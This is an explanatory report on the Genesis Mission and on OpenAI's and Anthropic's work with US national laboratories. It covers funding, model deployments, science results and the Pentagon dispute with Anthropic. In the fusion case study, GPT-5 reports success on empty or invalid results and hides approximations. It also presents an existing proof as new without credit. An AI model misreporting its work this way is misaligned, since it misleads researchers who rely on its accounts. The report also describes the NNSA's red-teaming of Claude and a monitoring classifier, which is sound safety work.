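# AI companies' science programmes and their partnerships with US national laboratories

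## What is the Genesis Mission, and what do AI companies contribute to it?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which do research that needs larger instruments or more secrecy than a university can usually manage. Several date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. Contractors run most of them for the government. The laboratories' research ranges from particle physics to the electricity grid, and three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE.

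Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have put frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) into US national laboratories. Most of this work now falls under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by the Department of Energy (DOE) that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The companies supply tools to the programme and join its research teams, and they also run their own science programmes outside it. Which role matters most depends on what each side has that the other cannot easily get, and on who pays.

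### What each side has

The laboratories employ roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025). Many hold security clearances, so they can work with classified material that most employees of an AI company are not allowed to see. The laboratories also operate particle accelerators, X-ray and neutron sources and some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. They also hold records of past experiments, and in slides from March 2026 the Department of Energy listed digitising eight decades of nuclear research as one of the mission's tasks. No company could recreate that archive, because much of it comes from reactors and tests that nobody will run again.

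The laboratories have no frontier models of their own. When Anthropic joined the mission in December 2025, it said the country would combine its supercomputers and decades of experimental data with the companies' AI. The laboratories also rely on companies for hardware. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, GovCIO Media reported. The chipmaker Nvidia is helping Argonne build two supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, and its rival AMD is the Department of Energy's (DOE's) partner on a third, Lux, at Oak Ridge. DOE brought Lux online in less than a year, according to its *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

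Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary for science who directs the mission, acknowledged in November that a "huge amount of effort" is still needed to turn the datasets the laboratories have collected into ones an AI system can use. The White House overstated how ready the data is when it said in July 2026 that the data and computing power for AI-driven science already exist in the laboratories and elsewhere in government.

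AI companies and the national laboratories held their first large joint event before the Genesis Mission existed. On 28 February 2025, a month after OpenAI's first agreement with the laboratories, about a thousand scientists at nine of them took part in the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". They spent the day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields and judging the answers. The event introduced the scientists to the newest models and gave the companies expert opinion on tasks that public benchmarks seldom cover, though a one-day trial like this produces impressions and contacts rather than findings.

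### From the executive order to the memoranda

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. Its main engineering project is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect the laboratories' computers, instruments and data with AI models so that researchers can use them together. Laboratory teams are building much of the platform through two projects. The American Science Cloud hosts models and data and gives users a common way to access the computers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds scientific models and reusable software to support them, and works out intellectual-property terms between laboratories and companies.

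The Department of Energy announced over $320 million in awards on 10 December 2025, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The money covered the two platform projects, 14 projects in robotics and automation, and 37 awards for preparing data and refining models. Zhang (2025), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, found that the funds went largely to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne for the models consortium.

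AI companies formally joined the Genesis Mission on 18 December 2025, when 24 organisations signed memoranda of understanding with the Department of Energy (DOE) (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Groq), cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and a few start-ups and non-profits. Each had either answered a DOE request for information or already had a project with DOE and the laboratories.

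A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent to cooperate. According to Particle News, the memoranda differ from service contracts in that they prepare the way for later agreements on specific projects. A signatory has publicly declared that it wants to work with DOE, which carries some reputational weight, but the announcement set no price, quantity or delivery date, and the parties need a further agreement to set them. The companies' offers that day therefore varied considerably in how firm they were. In the statements that PYMNTS collected in *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*, Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its science tools, starting that day, while OpenAI pointed to models it had already deployed.

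DOE added one condition to the announcement, that products made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", but did not define the phrase. In computing, the term normally describes software that does not depend on one maker's chips or system design, and that reading fits a list that includes five rival chipmakers. The condition would let a laboratory move its work from an Nvidia machine to an AMD machine without starting again. It is less clear whether the condition also covers the choice of AI model. A research workflow tuned for Claude may run on any computer and still perform badly with Gemini, and the wording does not address that kind of dependence.

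### The consortium, the funding call and the awards

On 9 February 2026, DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, where companies, universities and laboratories work together to turn general intentions into particular projects. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it more as a coordinating body than a research organisation. The consortium matches members with one another, publicises funding calls, executes agreements and hosts working groups on models, data standards, computing and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for DOE, administers the consortium. By July the members were all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. In November, Gil said around 70 organisations were participating.

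In February, DOE also published a list of 26 national challenges, such as planning the electricity grid faster, building self-driving laboratories and designing materials to specification. In March it offered $293 million to teams willing to work on 21 of them. The NNSA handles the security-related challenges separately. Small teams could apply for Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, in which they must show with numbers that AI improves a specific research workflow. Larger Phase II awards run for three years and, under the March terms, pay $6 million to $15 million. DOE received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By November the list had grown to 33 challenges, and 20 federal agencies were taking part.

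The Department of Energy (DOE) selected 278 projects on 22 July 2026. According to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), firms were the largest group of participants, with 157, compared with 142 universities and 16 laboratories. But firms lead only 19 projects, while universities lead 168 and laboratories 87. There are so many firms partly because DOE required every large team to include a private-sector partner. Most of these firms are not frontier AI companies. The frontier companies' models reach the teams through the platform, which gives every awardee access to software and models from industry partners. Selection did not guarantee funding, because DOE still had to negotiate each award and reserved the right to withdraw.

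In the next round, on 8 October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, and six more Phase I projects, to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, bringing its count for the year to 297. The term usually refers to AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The projects described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) are more conventional. DOE called the same sort of work "AI-enabled" in July, and only the label seems to have changed. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer replica of its SPARC fusion device to simulate and improve its operation. A team at the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. Fermilab will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

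### Federal money, requests and pledges

The sums announced for the mission include federal awards, funding requests that Congress has not granted, and industry pledges, the largest of which are for goods.

| Date | Amount | Kind | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | over $320 million | Awards | DOE |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Funding call | DOE |
| 22 July 2026 | over $5 billion | Commitments, partly for later years | More than 15 federal agencies |
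| 22 July 2026 | over $800 million | Pledges | Consortium members |
| 8 October 2026 | $159 million | Awards | DOE |
| 8 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Pledges of tools and credits | 11 companies |
| Fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | White House request, which both chambers rejected | Congress |
| November 2026 | about $467.8 million | Senate committee's draft ceiling for fiscal 2027 | Congress |

The $5 billion figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) and covers research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from across the government. The DOE call behind the 278 DOE projects offered $293 million, although Skinner (2026) reported that the projects would share up to $5 billion. Some of the agencies' plans also depend on future budgets. Skinner reported that the Department of War expected to commit over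 $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, gave the shares of three of the 11 companies: $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic published a figure of $150 million over three years the same day, in a notice under its *Partnerships*. If that sum is part of the $2.4 billion, the four companies account for $1.85 billion and the other seven for $550 million. Google is one of the seven, but Wilkinson gave no amount for it. The last figure on record for Google is from July, when Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model.

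The July and October pledges should not be added together. In November DOE put the total from consortium partners at $2.5 billion, less than the sum of the two announcements, so the October figure must include most of the July one. The pledges also cover different periods. IBM, for instance, pledged up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire (2026).

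Compute credits are prepaid use of a company's computers or models, and a dollar of credits is worth less to a laboratory than a dollar in cash. The company giving the credits decides what price to value them at. Three weeks after its pledge, Anthropic agreed to give government customers a 40% discount on Claude. If it values its credits at list price, $150 million of them buys only what an agency could have bought for $90 million under the discount. The credits cost the company even less to provide, because an additional software licence costs almost nothing, model time costs less than the company charges for it, and unused credits cost nothing. Laboratories also cannot spend credits on technicians, detectors or the tedious preparation of old data, where Gil sees much work left to do. The credits bring researchers to the company's products, and some of those researchers will become paying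 customers when the credits run out.

The pledges still have value, because scientists who need a frontier model can get it only from the company that owns it, and guaranteed computing time may be harder to get than money when advanced chips are scarce. The Department of Energy (2026) also counted scientific expertise and some direct funding among the July commitments, but did not say how much was cash.

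### Who pays for the rest

The mission depends on gifts partly because Congress has declined to pay for some of it. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would provide well under half that amount, spread across three DOE offices. DOE and the laboratories are operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The companies' October pledges are nominally about five times the committee's figure, but that figure covers one year and many of the pledges cover several.

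The most serious complaint about the mission within American science is that, under a frozen budget, it takes money from other research. Reports in the autumn of 2026 alleged that Gil's office was diverting funds to it from DOE's other science. Gil rejected the charge in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. DOE's way of paying for the mission explains the suspicion. Six existing DOE offices, including the Office of Science and the Office of Nuclear Energy, jointly issued the $293 million call, and DOE drew the $320 million of December 2025 from the 2025 tax law and "other DOE appropriations". A physicist whose grant shrinks in the same year may well see a transfer. But the offices could reply that they already worked on fusion, materials and accelerators, and that AI is a new way of doing that work. The totals are not enough to settle the matter,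 which would require a programme-by-programme comparison of what Congress intended and what DOE spent.

The wider federal research budget has intensified the dispute. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day of the announcement, the White House's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, and lawmakers questioned him about the cuts. If total funding falls while one programme grows, other research receives less money, whether or not anyone has moved funds improperly.

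Gil says Congress should provide more funding. He told Wilkinson in November that the mission was "limited by funding" and that it could not reach its intended scale over a decade "without Congress making it their own". He presented the partnerships as a way to ease that shortage, but they can do so only for the things the companies make.

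## What has OpenAI agreed with the laboratories, and what has OpenAI for Science produced?

OpenAI's most concrete contribution to the national laboratories is a copy of one of its models, which runs on a government supercomputer in New Mexico. OpenAI has also signed a looser agreement with the Department of Energy. OpenAI ran its own science programme, OpenAI for Science, for seven and a half months. The programme published work with a Livermore physicist and several mathematicians.

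### The January 2025 agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or another o-series model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI described Microsoft as its preferred partner for computing infrastructure but did not specify Microsoft's share of the work. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Los Alamos's gave a price.

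The announcement also mentioned 15,000 scientists, which is OpenAI's estimate of how many work across all the national laboratories. The agreement gave only researchers at the three weapons laboratories access to Venado, and OpenAI did not say how many of them would use the model.

Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease, protecting the electricity grid, developing energy resources and studying high-energy physics. It described nuclear security separately, as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. For that work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say whether it could veto a use the laboratory wanted.

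OpenAI and the national laboratories had already worked together. According to an OpenAI timeline, they began a joint study of AI safety in biology laboratories in July 2024, and Los Alamos published a report on OpenAI's first reasoning model that October.

### A model on the laboratory's own machine

Los Alamos built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. In the machine's first year, researchers used it for unclassified work on materials, DNA and the electricity grid. When the laboratory announced the partnership, it said it would install the model on Venado and move the machine to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It made the move in early 2025. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 and that researchers from all three weapons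 laboratories could use it.

On Venado, the model runs on the laboratory's own chips, so questions and answers can stay on the classified network. Researchers can therefore give it secret material that they could not send to a commercial website. When a scientist uses ChatGPT, by contrast, the question goes over the internet to a data centre, and the provider can record or filter the exchange, replace the model overnight or cut the customer off.

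The arrangement also has drawbacks. OpenAI cannot update an installed copy the way it updates its website, so the laboratory can end up with an older model. Los Alamos called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but an OpenAI researcher was already testing its successor, GPT-5, on a mathematics problem eight days earlier. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. OpenAI also sees much less than usual of how people use the model, so the promised review of nuclear uses depends on what the laboratory tells OpenAI's cleared staff.

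Moving Venado also narrowed the uses listed in January. In August the laboratory said the machine would now be used for science related to national security, such as research on the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. Researchers doing unclassified work on disease or energy must use OpenAI's models some other way, and many do. Los Alamos counted "hundreds of applications" across the national laboratories. The laboratory named no findings made with o3 in its August announcement, and work done on a classified machine may never be published in a journal.

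### The December 2025 memorandum

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with DOE on 18 December 2025 committed the company to much less than the Los Alamos agreement had. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a way for the two sides to share information and technical expertise and to coordinate their activities, including on the Genesis Mission. Like the other memoranda signed that day, it leaves projects to later agreements. OpenAI gave fusion energy as an example of a field where such an agreement might follow, because DOE's laboratories have the facilities, simulation software and data. OpenAI pledged no specific sum until October 2026, when it committed $200 million to the mission.

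### OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, announced OpenAI for Science in a post on 2 September 2025. He had left a physics doctorate at Stanford to work at start-ups, and later ran products at Twitter and Instagram. Weil (2025) said the goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument", a platform that would speed up discovery. He planned to hire a small team of leading academics who were "completely AI-pilled" (convinced of AI's promise) and good at communicating science, and to pair them with OpenAI's researchers.

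Alex Lupsasca, a black-hole physicist, was one of the first to join OpenAI for Science and kept his professorship at Vanderbilt University, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery*. Lupsasca had given GPT-5 Pro, the version that reasons for longest, an equation whose hidden symmetries he had recently worked out. GPT-5 Pro at first answered, wrongly, that the equation had none. After solving a simpler version of the problem, it found them in 18 minutes.

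In a March 2026 interview for Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026), Weil described the team as mainly an AI research group. Its mathematicians, physicists and biologists tried OpenAI's models on hard problems and used what they learned to improve the models. In January 2026, the team also released Prism, a web application it built for writing scientific papers with AI help. Weil said the aim was for 100 scientists to win 100 Nobel Prizes with OpenAI's technology, rather than for OpenAI to win one.

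### A fusion model in six hours

The programme's main publication, the November 2025 paper by Bubeck and colleagues, contains a case study on how a fusion burn spreads, by Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until a hot spot at its centre begins to fuse. The reaction releases fast particles that heat the colder, denser fuel around the hot spot. Whether the burn continues depends partly on how density rises between the hot spot and the cold fuel. Spears asked GPT-5 Pro to help find the best density profile.

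The model produced a simplified simulation in which the fuel does not move. At each point, the temperature changes according to how much heat flows in from neighbouring fuel, how much the fusion particles deposit and how much escapes as radiation. GPT-5 Pro also chose the numerical method and wrote the code within minutes, a job that Spears thought would have taken a few working days. Spears supplied the question and helped to define the density profile, which follows the formula

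ρ(x) = ρ₀ + s·x + c·x²

where ρ₀ is the density of the hot spot, x the distance from its edge, s the slope and c the curvature. The program then rescales the curve so that it ends at the density of the cold fuel.

Finding useful settings took Spears a few hours. The simulated fuel exploded if the hot spot was too strong, and the burn did not spread if it was too weak. Spears called GPT-5 "a bad designer" because it returned empty, noisy or invalid results and reported success. It also replaced detailed calculations with approximations without disclosing this, though it usually fixed such faults once Spears pointed them out. In the finished simulations, the burn travelled fastest, at up to about 100 kilometres a second, for a narrow band of combinations of slope and curvature.

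To check this, Spears asked GPT-5 for a theory of why those profiles worked best, and the theory's predicted band lay close to the simulated one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5 helped produce both. The written explanation also conflicts with the formula. According to the explanation, negative curvature produces a "gentle initial rise" in density beside the hot spot, followed by a steeper one. But when c is negative, the formula makes density rise fastest at the start and then level off. The simulations may still have identified the best profiles, but the explanation needs correcting before anyone uses it to design a capsule. Spears presented the fusion model as a testbed for developing theory and planning later experiments, and did not test it against an actual fusion shot.

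The exercise took Spears about six hours. He estimated that it would otherwise have taken six person-months, and put the speedup at "about a factor of 1000". But six months of full-time work is roughly 960 hours, which makes the factor about 160. That figure is still an estimate, since nobody did the work the slow way for comparison.

Spears used GPT-5 Pro on a laptop for the case study and published the conversation. The work did not depend on the Los Alamos deployment, in which Venado was running o3 on a classified network. According to OpenAI's recap of an event with Weil that December, Spears described AI agents that could plan thousands of simulation runs and process the output, but added that the models often cannot tell when they have produced something meaningful until a person corrects them.

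### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them, and at the end of October 2025 it marked 685 of 1,105 as "open". The label means roughly that a mathematician has looked for a published solution and failed to find one. Some of the problems marked "open" had been solved decades earlier, in papers that few people remembered.

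Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI and Harvard used GPT-5 to search for such papers. They gave the model a link to each open problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution online. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke checked the references by hand. One solution was a side remark in a 1961 paper that relied on an earlier article in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

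In October 2025 Weil announced on Twitter that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected publicly, the claim was immediately discredited, and Weil deleted the post, according to TechCrunch's *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* (2026). GPT-5 had found existing proofs rather than producing new ones. The search was still useful because it saved mathematicians from working on questions that others had already answered. Weil co-wrote the November paper, which listed the ten problems under literature search.

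The same paper did contain one newly solved Erdős problem, number 848. It concerns sets of whole numbers between 1 and N in which, for any two members a and b (or one member taken twice), ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because ab + 1 is then always divisible by 25. They make up 4% of all whole numbers, and Erdős asked whether any such set could be larger.

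Wouter van Doorn had already shown, in an argument on Bloom's website, that no such set could contain more than about 11% of the numbers, and Stijn Cambie had suggested how to sharpen it. Given a prompt that drew on Cambie's comment, GPT-5 Pro proposed a new step after 21 minutes. If the set contains even one number whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18 (the other remainder that works), that number restricts the others so severely that the set can hold at most about 5.5% of the numbers. The model made numerous errors when it tried to go further. Sawhney and Sellke then showed that if the exceptional number is even, the limit falls to 3.8%, which is already below 4%. They worked through the remaining cases themselves and published a full proof, which holds once N is large enough.

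The paper also describes the reverse mistake, in which a model presents an old proof as new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof that they thought was new. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had reproduced it without naming the source, although GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper when asked afresh.

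Later results were better checked. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had contributed to solutions of four open Erdős problems by January 2026. A second AI system, Aristotle, translated proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the mathematician Terence Tao validated the solutions.

### The end of the programme and the results of autumn 2026

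Weil left OpenAI on 17 April 2026, writing that OpenAI for Science was "being decentralized into other research teams", according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. OpenAI closed Prism as a separate product and moved its team of about ten to Codex, the company's coding tool. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that OpenAI wanted to bring the science work into the groups that build models, products and infrastructure. OpenAI was cutting side projects ahead of a possible stock-market listing, and the head of its Sora video application left the same day. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* described the change as dismantling the science programme in a turn towards business customers. The day before Weil left, his team released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research and drug discovery.

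OpenAI's largest mathematical results came six months after it split up OpenAI for Science. On 26 October 2026 it released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The refutation included a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two major open problems in optimisation. These results are far more important than the Erdős problem of a year earlier. OpenAI for Science did not produce them, though some of its former members may have contributed from their new teams.

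The laboratories benefit from this general work too. When OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science made with its Astra model, it also mentioned a plasma group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The group had used GPT and Codex to write open-source software that national laboratories and companies use to design fusion devices.

### Was it mainly marketing?

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that the programme was mainly marketing. OpenAI announced the January 2025 agreement at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, where Weil was due to demonstrate unreleased technology, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. The science programme recruited for enthusiasm and communication skills as well as expertise. It also promoted an ambition to "compress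 25 years of scientific progress into 5" (OpenAI's *Hybrid Event*, 2025), but no result from its short life comes close to supporting that ambition.

Weil's launch post had a similar flaw to the deleted tweet. Its first example was that GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound by 50% in a paper it attributed to Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher. Three other mathematicians had written that paper, and they had already posted a second version with a better bound than the model's. In units where the original bound was 1, GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5, while the mathematicians had reached 1.75, the best possible value. Bubeck's account in the November paper acknowledges this and presents the exercise as a test of whether the model could rediscover a known result.

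Half of the paper's 14 authors had an OpenAI affiliation. The others included Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, who had found GPT-5 useful for saving time but had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution to his research. The paper includes full proofs and links to many of the conversations, so outsiders can check the mathematics. In OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), Weil acknowledged that the cases were "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample. They show that GPT-5 could help an expert, but not how often it did, or how much time researchers lost on failed attempts.

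OpenAI said in January 2026 that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and that weekly messages on those subjects had risen by 47% during 2025. These figures measure use rather than discovery, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in both. In the same document, OpenAI asks the federal government to give researchers, including those at the national laboratories, large-scale access to frontier models, much as it allots telescope time.

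The charge that the programme was marketing fits OpenAI's promotion of it better than it fits the research. Problem 848 now has a proof, and Spears got a working simulation in a few hours. OpenAI's general research teams produced much stronger mathematics after the break-up, so the break-up does not show that the company lost interest in science. But it left the laboratories without a dedicated science team at OpenAI to work with, four months after the memorandum had presented that team's work as the context for their collaboration.

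## What has Anthropic done with the Department of Energy, and how did its dispute with the government affect the work?

Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy (DOE) began in April 2024, when the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started testing whether Claude would give users dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Over the next 20 months, Anthropic built a monitoring tool with the agency, made Claude available to all staff at Lawrence Livermore and joined the Genesis Mission. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over a Pentagon contract. DOE had no part in the dispute.

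### Testing Claude for nuclear risk

A private company cannot easily judge whether its model reveals dangerous information about nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge it would need is secret. NNSA staff, who have that knowledge, spent a year "red teaming" Claude in a secure environment, posing as hostile users to try to draw harmful answers out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November, a month after President Biden called on DOE and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. Anthropic described the procedure in August 2025 but gave no results.

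The NNSA then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring some of Claude's traffic.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

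The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so if h is the harmful share of the test set, then

0.052 × h = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. Only around 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could still get through 80 of them without a mistake. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, and even a small error rate matters. Suppose that one in a thousand is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then raise about ten false alarms for every real one.

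The classifier raised false alarms once it was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the headlines. A second program, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was switched on. Anthropic did not report detection or false-alarm rates for live traffic.

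Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise is for show. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Anthropic could answer that a model might also help by explaining and organising public material, and that it is useful to know who is asking. The NNSA's red team is better placed to judge how much Claude could help, but outsiders cannot check its findings.

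### Claude at Lawrence Livermore

In July 2025 Anthropic extended Claude for Enterprise, the version it sells to organisations, to all of Lawrence Livermore's roughly 10,000 staff. This followed a pilot and a day in March when about 3,200 of them tried the model. The uses Anthropic listed included fusion research, 3D printing, simulation code and emergency response, where Claude would help analyse data from the Livermore centre that tracks hazardous releases into the air. The announcement contained no scientific findings.

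It listed nuclear deterrence among the research fields Claude would support. Anthropic was therefore willing to serve a weapons laboratory, and the limits that later caused the dispute did not rule out all military work.

Unlike the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, Claude for Enterprise runs in commercial data centres, so Livermore would lose access if its account ended.

### The December 2025 partnership

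On 18 December 2025, the day it signed its memorandum with DOE, Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" covering energy, the biological and life sciences, and scientific productivity. Anthropic would offer DOE's researchers Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for them. The engineers are the more unusual part of the offer, because few laboratories can get a model's makers to adapt it to their instruments.

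The engineers would build three kinds of tool. Agents are models that take actions, such as running a program or searching a database, and use the results to choose the next step. Model Context Protocol servers are small programs that connect Claude to an outside tool or data source through a common standard. Claude Skills are packages of instructions and files that Claude loads when a task requires specialised knowledge.

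One job that Anthropic thought Claude could speed up is permitting, the official review that an energy project must pass before construction. The tools could work together as in the following example, though Anthropic did not describe a design. A company applies to run a power line across federal land. One server connects Claude to the agency's past environmental reviews and another to maps of protected habitats, while a Skill holds the agency's checklist and report format. An agent reads the application, finds earlier reviews of the same area, compares the application with the checklist, and drafts a list of missing documents and likely conflicts. An official then checks the draft and makes the decision. The official would save time on searching and reading, though delays from lawsuits or staff shortages would remain.

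Much of the announcement described what Anthropic hoped to do. The company "seeks to provide" the access and the engineers, and "aspires to expand" its existing arrangements through "potential future arrangements". It also said Claude could draw on fifty years of DOE research, although many of those records are not yet in a form that AI can use. The only completed work it cited was the nuclear classifier and the Livermore roll-out. The government turned against Anthropic ten weeks after the announcement.

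### From a Pentagon contract to a government-wide order

In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February.

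The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, cancelled an agreement that had offered Claude to agencies for $1 a year and removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed DOE among the agencies at risk, because Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley were using Claude.

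News reports differed on how long agencies had. PBS reported that most had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once and that only the Pentagon had six months. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, understood the six months to apply to agencies generally, and DOE acted on that reading. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

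Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that means a supplier endangers national security and that bars the supplier from certain contracts. His public statement went further, forbidding any company that does business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have covered several of DOE's laboratories whatever DOE decided, because the contractors that run them, such as Battelle at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also work for the Pentagon.

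### The government's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argued that the law, rather than a supplier's terms of service, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. It insisted on access for "all lawful purposes", as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported, but said it did not intend to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic had prohibited. It objected to a company having any veto, and warned that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. The Justice Department then extended the argument beyond the military. In a March court filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026), it wrote that Anthropic's terms had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch".

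Anthropic replied that it had asked for two narrow assurances and otherwise supported military work. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" drop them. If the Pentagon had no plans for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, it would lose little by promising not to use Claude for them. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which Sam Altman announced shortly after the ban, gave this argument some support. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic also argued in court that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, and that a ruling against it would put at risk any American company that refused a Pentagon demand.

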